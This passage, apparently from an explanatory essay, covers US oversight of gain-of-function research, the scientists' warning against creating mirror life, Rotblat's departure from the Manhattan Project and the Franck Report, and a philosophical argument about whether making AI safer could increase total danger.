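The pause covered more research than its designers intended. KCUR (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, complained to the advisory board that her order from NIH also covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. Under the government's published guidance, most surveillance was supposed to continue. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Collins later counted 21 projects affected and 10 exempted over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

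The 2017 framework set the terms on which the work could resume. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. Such a pathogen counted as enhanced if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses taken from nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. An agency such as NIH had to refer a proposal to HHS if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would involve an enhanced pathogen. But GAO found in 2023 that HHS had given the agencies no standard for interpreting that phrase. One official might therefore refer a proposal that another would let through.

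HHS reviewers weighed the risks and benefits of each proposal and sent the funding agency a non-binding recommendation. They had reviewed three proposals by January 2023, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. At least two received funding to make a pathogen more transmissible. The grants for work under the framework had ended by late 2021.

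A dispute in 2022 showed how much depended on referral. Researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested the hybrid on mice. The project had not been referred to HHS, so its reviewers could not decide beforehand whether the work was acceptable. Critics thought it should have gone through the extra review. The researchers answered that it was not gain-of-function research, since the hybrid killed a smaller share of the mice than the original strain did, and that NIH had not directly funded the experiments.

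The policy of May 2024 was meant to close such gaps. It extended the list of agents and required researchers and their institutions to assess proposals before the government did. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it. NIH (2025) then ended support for work that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research if it was done in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for such work elsewhere.

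This time the dispute was about how much research the government had stopped. NIH suspended more than 40 awards in July 2025, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of the disease. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute had shortened the list by judging which projects were actually dangerous. NIH called that judgement inappropriate, and Memoli ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspended work was already under close review and that stopping it would slow the search for treatments and diagnostics. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people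 a year, so mistakenly suspending research on it also harms people, even if nobody can identify them.

### What the 2026 policy changes

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome may still receive funding after review. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition.

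The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either class. If it might, a committee at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work within the rules. A new federal body of officials and outside experts then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The federal body may also check up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared harmless, and an institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for a false declaration. The policy encourages institutions to put local residents on their committees but does not require it, whereas the 1978 rules for recombinant DNA required two outside members.

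The new wording still leaves officials to interpret vague terms. In 2017 they had to guess what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Now they must distinguish a "substantial" risk, which means a ban, from a "potential" one, which means a review. The policy explains "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial, but gives no similar explanation of "substantial". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the distinction critical and advises institutions to have defensible procedures for drawing it. Under a footnote, reviewers must also weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A project might therefore escape the ban because its expected benefits are large, even though the policy's opening rules such research out "in any circumstance".

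Critics and defenders of the research both read the policy as a real restriction. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomed it, and concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it forbids experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal of ASM argued the country should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful work. These ordinary safety measures would partly address Lipsitch's worry about leaks but do little about Esvelt's worry about publication.

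The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the new body and 17 November for the agencies' guidance. Projects that NIH flagged under the 2025 order stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Like the Asilomar-era guidelines, the ban works through grants, so a company that takes no federal money can ignore it. Institutions that do take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the U.S. Government concedes that stopping such work nationwide would need a new law.

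### What a low refusal rate can mean

The number of projects that officials treated as dangerous has varied widely. The 2014 pause affected 21 projects. HHS reviewed three proposals in the first five years of the 2017 framework. In 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards and flagged 172 others. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some cover projects under way and others cover new proposals. Even so, the amount of dangerous research cannot have risen and fallen that sharply, and the counts also varied because officials kept changing the definition of dangerous research.

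The fall from 21 to three has several possible explanations. The 2017 definition covered only pathogens that could cause a pandemic in people, while the pause covered work that might make any flu virus more harmful in mammals. Researchers may have dropped or redesigned risky proposals because they expected a hard review. Or agencies may have failed to refer proposals that they should have. Only the second explanation would mean that the review deterred dangerous work.

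At most one of the three proposals failed to win funding, but that doesn't settle the question, because a review that approves nearly everything may still restrain research if scientists know what it would reject and don't apply. If the review did restrain research, early enquiries to NIH staff should include ideas that scientists dropped or made safer once they heard about the extra scrutiny. Funded projects should be less risky than their first drafts, for example because they use a strain that cannot spread between people. And if outside experts took a random sample of proposals that NIH had not referred, they should find few that belonged in the review.

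If the review merely licensed the work, the record would show proposals passing with changes to their paperwork but not to their experiments, and the sample would include risky projects that nobody had referred. Officials could also test the reviewers by submitting an invented proposal that independent experts had already judged unacceptable. It would also help to know where rejected projects went. If a scientist who expects refusal gets the same experiment funded by a foundation or a foreign government, the review has kept the US government out of the experiment without making anyone safer.

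Very little of this evidence is public. GAO found in 2026 that HHS tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens but does not share the figures more widely. The department had still not acted on GAO's 2023 advice to define its terms and to publish more about its reviewers and how they apply their criteria. Without those records, both defenders who say review deters dangerous research and critics who say it is a rubber stamp are guessing.

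The available evidence suggests that the 2014 pause restrained research and that the 2017 framework restrained it much less. Eleven of the 21 paused projects never received an exemption. The framework was the condition for restarting research. NIH lifted the pause on the day HHS issued it, and Collins expected the new process to "help to facilitate" responsible research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Officials said that the paused projects would go through the new review, yet only three proposals reached it in five years. The framework licensed research in that its approval allowed work to proceed, but this would be a fault only if the risks of the approved experiments outweighed their benefits.

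The 2026 policy could restrain dangerous research or license it. The new body must report its recommendations publicly each year, except for secret information, so outsiders may finally see how often it turns projects down. But approval will also carry more weight than before, because an institution can show worried neighbours an official finding that its project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. If reviewers classify projects carelessly, the ban will make the research it still allows look safer than it is.

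### The biodefence exception

Governments face the same difficulty when they study biological weapons to defend against them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may therefore hold a deadly pathogen, and perhaps improve it, if it can plausibly say it is testing a vaccine. The treaty has no inspectorate to check such claims, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created one.

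That same year the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agents, to learn how well the bomb would work. The Pentagon was planning to make a strain of anthrax bacteria that Russian scientists had described as able to defeat a vaccine. Officials defended both projects as protective, understandably, since it is hard to know whether a vaccine works against a strain one doesn't have. Critics objected that the treaty bans weapons designed for hostile use whatever the builder's motive, and that Washington would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Moscow.

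Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, has argued for more openness in biodefence because outsiders can see laboratories and equipment but not intentions. If one state expands secret defensive research, its rivals may suspect a weapons programme and expand their own, which gives each side better evidence that the threat is real. There is also a case for secrecy, because a government that published the weak points of its vaccines would help an attacker. Lentzos also helps run a project that maps the world's highest-containment laboratories, which shows where such research could take place without revealing its results.

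A defensive programme can also supply an attacker. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the Bureau was right, the programme provided the spores and the skill. The government responded to the attacks by spending far more on biodefence, which gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens.

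US rules on civilian research also make allowances for defence. In 2014 an agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, which is close to the reason scientists give for doing gain-of-function research. Nearly half the affected projects qualified for an exemption. The 2026 policy is tighter on paper. A project critical to national security can get a review within 30 days, but not an exemption from the ban. However, the policy does not affect the development of countermeasures against biological weapons. How much that permits will depend on officials who may be unable to publish their reasons.

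No one in government adds up the risk from all the approved projects. Reviewers look at one project at a time, so they can reasonably approve each one while the number of laboratories grows and the total risk rises. The US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from the country's high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. As of December 2025, the government had not created such a body.

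## What happens when scientists refuse the work instead of making it safer?

Critics of safety work inside dangerous projects usually recommend that scientists refuse the work altogether. Refusal sometimes stops a technology, but sometimes it only removes one objector from the project. In 2024 a group of biologists, including some who had hoped to create mirror life, argued that nobody should create it. In 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project, which continued without him.

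### What mirror life is and why it might be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. Scientists might eventually build one, though, and the first would most likely be a bacterium.

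Some biologists expected this difference to make mirror life safe. In their book *Regenesis*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed that it would not interact with or affect other life, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

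Five years later Church and the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had both hoped to help create mirror life, were among 38 scientists who argued against creating it. They published their case in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that most of them had at first doubted the danger.

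Their main concern is that immune systems recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror microbe's molecules have the wrong shapes. For example, mirror proteins resist the enzymes that cut proteins into pieces for immune cells to inspect, and in experiments they did not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. Their unchecked growth inside the body could be enough to kill, even without toxins or any special adaptation to people. Animals and plants might be vulnerable for similar reasons.

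Mirror bacteria might also spread outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

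All of this is prediction, since nobody has made a mirror organism. *Mirror life* (2025), the UK Government Office for Science's notes from an expert roundtable, points out that mismatched molecules might also stop a mirror bacterium from invading host cells. The experts at the roundtable did not know whether this would outweigh the bacterium's advantage in evading the immune system.

### Why the authors did not trust containment

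Adamala and colleagues considered the two kinds of barrier that the 1976 recombinant DNA rules had combined. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But the bacterium might evolve to live without the nutrient, or someone might make a mistake, and adding more such dependencies would lower the risk without removing it. Biologists could also work in a high-containment laboratory, but such laboratories have accidents. The same objections apply to any dangerous microbe, but Adamala and colleagues feared that a single escape of mirror bacteria might be irreversible.

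They also objected that even if a contained mirror bacterium never escaped, someone could engineer the safeguards out of it comparatively easily. Another laboratory could copy the method and leave the safeguards out. Making the first mirror bacterium safely would therefore solve most of the problem for anyone who wanted to make a dangerous one.

They also did not think treatments could make up for an escape. A few existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, but nobody could give them to every infected animal and plant, let alone to whole ecosystems.

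The British roundtable noted that scientists would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. In the 1970s, by contrast, researchers could test the bacteria they planned to use. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, and developing ways to detect mirror bacteria, without making the bacteria or their key precursors. This is also safety work, but outside any project to create the organism.

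### From a warning to a funding ban

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life is not extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to stop anyone making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and proposed considering a system to monitor purchases of the raw materials. They did not recommend new restrictions on most work on synthetic cells or on research into individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs.

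The British roundtable met in January 2025, and two of its 12 participants, Gregory Winter and Yizhi Cai, had signed the *Science* paper. The group wanted funders, researchers and governments to prevent the creation of mirror organisms that can replicate, but warned that banning all mirror research would deprive Britain of useful products and the ability to manage the risks. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the *Science* paper's recommendations in September 2025. It also lists meetings in Paris and Manchester and a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. The encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that several philanthropic funders said they would not pay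 for such work.

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in creating mirror life. It also reported that some scientists would stop earlier, before building a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, called for a global forum to agree on red lines. In July the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing mirror life, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises. RAND's researchers want the United States to work with China in particular, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from the Russian-language outlet kz24.news, reported another international conference in Singapore on 28 September.

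All of these were advice, but the US policy of 20 July 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appears only in footnotes, which do not mention the mirror genomes or proteins that the *Science* paper also sought to prevent. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so a scientist could still use a federal grant to design a mirror organism on a computer. The ban does not cover privately funded work.

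### What made refusal cheap

The authors did give something up. Adamala stopped her work on mirror cells, telling the *New York Times* "We're not going to do it", according to ZME Science. But no company was selling mirror organisms and no patient depended on them. Only some laboratories had made a mirror cell their goal, and the authors thought one was at least a decade away. Researchers who gave up that goal could stay in the field because related research could continue.

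The benefits the scientists gave up were small but may not be zero. Mirror bacteria could be used to produce mirror-image drugs. WHO thinks advances in chemical synthesis could supply these drugs instead, but the British roundtable noted that chemists cannot yet make some promising molecules on a large scale, and called this a key motivation for developing mirror organisms. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the debate has concentrated on the dangers and neglected the opportunities.

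Scientists who defend other dangerous research have also found mirror life easy to reject. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, both supporters of gain-of-function research, applied a test they had written for risky experiments. They asked whether the work addresses a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise the danger. They concluded that making mirror organisms fails the test. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, replies that the experiments that made H5N1 airborne in ferrets also fail it. Imperiale and Casadevall could answer that an escaped flu virus would not threaten human survival and that the flu work had a clearer purpose. Still, flu researchers would have had to abandon existing programmes, and almost nobody had to do that to reject mirror life.

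Nobody could have built mirror life by 2026 anyway, so its absence is not evidence that the refusal worked. A better test is whether capable laboratories and their funders still abstain when building it looks achievable. Abstaining may become harder, since the permitted research is also making mirror life easier to build. Once biologists can assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, and chemists can make mirror versions of those parts, someone could build a mirror bacterium the same way. Scientists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that falling costs could allow a wider range of people to try.

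### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, to stop Germany from using such a weapon. In a passage reproduced by Miller (2005), he recalls persuading himself that only an Allied bomb could do this. He imagined that the Allies would threaten to retaliate but never use their bomb, even against Germany. This was an early version of the argument that someone worse may build a dangerous technology first.

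That reason weakened while he was at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying each day in the fight against Germany. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he later said he had doubted the German threat from the beginning but couldn't be sure that Germany would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, he asked to leave.

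The reason Rotblat's colleagues gave him most often for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

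Rotblat could not try to persuade them, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The chief had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He imposed the ban even after Rotblat showed that the reports were fabricated and he conceded that the file was worthless. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

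Rotblat's departure did not visibly slow the project, which tested a bomb in July 1945. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. His colleagues did not know why he had left, so his example could not encourage others to follow. Several leading physicists might have delayed the project by resigning together and explaining why, but the security rules were designed to prevent that kind of discussion.

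Rotblat had far more influence after the war. He moved into medical physics to choose how people applied his work. He also helped to found Britain's Atomic Scientists Association, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around the country by train. His later work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led in 1957 to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons privately. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for their efforts to reduce the part nuclear weapons play in international affairs.

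It is hard to say how much this achieved. Historians often credit Pugwash with helping prepare the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but governments had their own reasons to sign it. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the 1980s. Forty years after he left, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would refuse such work in a similar war.

### The scientists who stayed and objected

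Some of the scientists who stayed used their position to argue about how the government should use the bomb. In June 1945 Arthur Compton, who sat on the scientific panel advising the government, briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory on the policy discussions, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A committee under the physicist James Franck responded within days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government to demonstrate the first bomb to representatives of many countries, on a desert or barren island, rather than drop it on Japan without warning.

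The Franck Report based its case against a surprise atomic attack on Japan mainly on the arms race it expected to follow. It argued that the United States could not keep the basic physics secret or control all the uranium. Without an effective agreement, a race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration, and a surprise attack would make other countries less willing to trust American proposals for control. The report argued that even people with no hope of an agreement should want to delay the bomb's first use, because the United States would have time to extend its lead.

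The committee continued to support building the bomb. If a demonstration failed, they would have allowed its use against Japan with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. If the government postponed a demonstration, they wanted strong support for further development. They had the access that defenders of inside work consider valuable, but they used it to argue about the bomb's use rather than against its construction.

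The government's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, answered on 16 June, five days after the report was dated. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. The panel also claimed no special competence in political and military questions, although the Franck committee thought that scientists' knowledge obliged them to speak on those questions.

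Military censors later inked out one sentence of the report and softened others. The committee had called the bomb a million times more destructive than the rocket bombs used in the war, and a censor changed the figure to a thousand. The government dropped both bombs without a demonstration.

Franck and colleagues estimated fairly accurately that other countries might take three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Their report left a considered argument for international control, whereas Rotblat could not explain why he was leaving Los Alamos. Neither staying nor leaving changed the decision to use the bomb, and some people from both groups later met at Pugwash to work on the consequences.

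### When does refusal stop a technology?

Whether refusal prevents the technology from being built depends heavily on how many groups are able to build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each capable group has a 95% chance of abstaining and that the groups decide independently. The chance that they all abstain is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of groups. The table compares making one group certain to abstain with raising every group's chance to 99%.

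| Capable groups | Chance that all abstain | If one group is certain to abstain | If every group's chance rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 38% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 37% |

When many groups could do the work, one refusal makes little difference unless it changes what the others do. Much of the value of publishing the mirror-life warning in *Science* came from its potential to influence other groups. The organisers have since taken the argument to laboratories elsewhere. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes how James Smith, one of the warning's authors, sent a subtitled video message to a meeting of Japanese researchers who build synthetic cells. But if one laboratory announces that it is trying to build a mirror bacterium, others may decide that their own restraint is pointless.

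The effect of refusing also depends on who refuses. In late 1944 only the Manhattan Project was close to a bomb, so if its leaders had stopped, they would have delayed nuclear weapons for years. Rotblat's decision to leave had no such effect because he was one employee among many. Some of the scientists who wrote the *Science* paper ran their own laboratories and could end a line of research there.

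Refusal is also more likely to work when the technology is far from completion. Opponents of mirror life have time to persuade funders and block the precursors before anyone has a nearly finished organism to defend. By contrast, by December 1944 the US government had spent heavily on the bomb and was fighting a war in which it expected to use it. But people also give up little by abstaining early, so their promises are weak evidence of what they will do later.

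How long a refusal lasts depends partly on the benefits scientists give up. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research was always meant to be temporary, and the benefits biologists expected gave them a strong reason to resume. Mirror life offers modest benefits, but RAND's researchers list people who might still break a ban on it: those who reject the warnings, those who think they can control the risks, and those who want a weapon. Refusal by responsible scientists will not stop people who want a weapon, although it may deny them a working organism to copy.

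Researchers who resign from AI companies today are in a situation closer to Rotblat's, because there are several well-funded developers and products are already on sale. However, they are usually freer than he was to say why they left.

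## Can making a technology safer increase the total danger?

People who stay on a dangerous project to make it safer usually assume that a safer project poses less danger to the world. There are two main arguments that this can be false. The first, which three philosophers set out in 2024 with AI in mind, is that safety work can postpone a failure until the technology is powerful enough to do far more damage. The second is risk compensation, in which developers respond to each gain in safety by taking more risk. Economists have debated risk compensation since the 1970s, mostly using evidence about car drivers.

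### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from much higher could kill her, so a bystander who knows all this should not give her the chalk.

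In the AI version, the chalk is a safety measure and the height is the power of the system. The argument has four premises:

- Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. For AI, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- Getting worse: the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
- Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
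- Common decency: if one expects an action to make things worse, one shouldn't do it.

Together, these premises imply that nobody should provide the safety measure. The second and third premises are about expected outcomes, so they allow for luck. If there are pillows and spikes at the foot of the cliff, a high fall may turn out better than a low one, but the argument only requires high falls to be worse on average.

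Cappelen and colleagues' argument is about safety measures that let a technology grow more powerful before it first goes badly wrong. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door does not produce more capable burglars. Maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and therefore deadlier crashes, but Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh that. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety.

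They offer the argument partly as a puzzle. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false.

### How likely must lasting success be?

The first premise looks too strong, since few people are certain that AI will cause a disaster, but the conclusion can hold without certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early failure does 10 units of harm and a late failure does 100. Without safety work, the early failure happens. With safety work, there is a probability q that no failure ever happens, and otherwise the late failure does. The expected harm with safety work is then 100 × (1 − q), which is below 10 only if q is more than 90%. On these numbers, a researcher who thought her work gave humanity an 80% chance of avoiding failure forever should not do it.

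The threshold depends on how much worse the late failure is than the early one. If the late failure does twice as much harm, safety work needs a better than 50% chance of lasting success. If it does a hundred times as much, safety work needs a better than 99% chance.

This calculation assumes that the early failure ends the danger. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, but AI developers might pause after a disaster and then carry on. Let r be the chance that an early failure leads people to stop or to fix the problem for good. Without safety work, the expected harm is now 10 + 100 × (1 − r), because the late failure may still follow the early one. Safety work reduces the expected harm if q is greater than r − 0.1.

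| Chance that an early failure prevents the late one (r) | Chance of lasting success that safety work needs (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 90% |
| 75% | More than 65% |
| 50% | More than 40% |
| 10% | Any chance above zero |

If r is below 10%, safety work is worth doing even if the late failure is certain, because it prevents the early one. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect the first serious accident to bring development to a lasting halt. The history of other technologies only moderately supports that expectation. The US paused funding for dangerous virus research after the laboratory lapses of 2014, but only temporarily. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was deliberate, but it showed what nuclear weapons could do, and governments went on building more of them for decades.

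### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They need to show more than that safety work makes disasters rarer, because the next disaster would then probably come later, when AI is more powerful, which is the problem described in the argument.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the optimists. The first is that every safety measure has bottlenecks, because it depends on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators, programmers and devices that cut the power. The second, which they call the perfection barrier, is that near-perfect safety takes very fine control, while causing damage does not. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye, similarly, can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. The third is that more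 powerful AI may not reliably help to keep AI safe. Even if its capacities to protect and to harm stay evenly matched on average, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be enough for a catastrophe.

There are good reasons to think that lasting safety is hard to achieve, but they don't show that it is impossible. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of a failure within a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of a failure ever happening is under 10%. The optimist therefore needs safety to keep improving, but doesn't need it to be perfect in any given year. If human error keeps the yearly risk above some fixed minimum, a failure will eventually happen. Cappelen and colleagues think there is probably such a minimum, but they don't estimate it.

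Mitigators accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same bottlenecks limit this work too, and that repairing damage is harder than causing it and, in the case of deaths, impossible. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple would take extraordinary precision.

Mitigation can also backfire by changing when the failure happens. If it delays the failure, the system will be more powerful when it fails. Even if the average date stays the same, mitigation may make very early and very late failures more likely. Suppose the damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely in year 5 and year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the expected damage rises to 125 units.

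However, they concede that handles bolted to the rock might be a good idea overall. The handles would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. A lot of AI safety work could be like this. For example, a monitoring system may give a company the confidence to release a stronger model, but it may also let staff shut the model down quickly when something goes wrong.

Holists say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Some think a serious first failure would teach people how to avoid later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make each climb worse, they also make a series of climbs worse. This reply assumes that people learn too little from one climb to change the next, which these holists dispute. Other holists think the benefits of AI would outweigh even an eventual catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues call a dangerous gamble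 on very uncertain benefits.

The most persuasive holist reply starts from a case in which no one can prevent the worst outcome. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and a bystander can save only the village. If she does, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total number of deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so she should obviously save the village.

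Cappelen and colleagues describe holism as an attack on their comparison premise, but that premise is true in this case, since saving the village does make the first attack bigger. The "getting worse" premise fails instead, because a bigger first attack comes with a smaller total loss. In the calculation above, r is zero. They reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming regardless, and that AI which seems safe may attract more funding and so bring the catastrophe sooner. They agree that such cases are complicated.

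### What other people have said about the climber

Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They had also posted it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where readers raised brief objections. One reader asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. The objection has some force, because anyone who grants that failure is coming and that safety work makes it worse has already accepted most of the conclusion. But many people who work on AI safety privately hold something close to the first two premises, so the argument is useful for showing them what follows if the third is also true.

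Another reader objected that campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly want to halt AI development, which is more like talking the climber down than giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues would probably agree, since they list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

A third reader, who had proposed methods for aligning AI, admitted that their own work was open to the criticism that making AI safer can increase the total danger. But the reader added that people seem to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. If that is right, the criticism is weaker, because developers will build equally powerful AI without the safety methods and be more likely to cause an accident.

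Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote a follow-up paper, *AI Survival Stories*, with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. In their published replies to its critics, the three say that their arguments don't prove alignment will fail, and that they never claimed its chance of success was extremely low. They also defend what they call accident leveraging, which means preparing to use an AI accident, if one happens, to win a ban on further development. They stress that this does not include causing accidents, or allowing accidents that one could have been expected to prevent. That restriction is hard to reconcile with the advice to withhold the chalk, since the bystander withholds it so that the climber will fall sooner.

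The same replies contain evidence both for and against the idea that an accident would stop development. They include the argument that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it, so an early accident would be more likely to lead to a ban than a late one. But according to the replies, unrest over automation has usually delayed new machinery rather than stopped it permanently. They also express doubt that a ban in Europe would restrain the United States or China.

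### What happened when cars became safer

Risk compensation doesn't require a failure to be inevitable, only that someone can choose how much risk to take.

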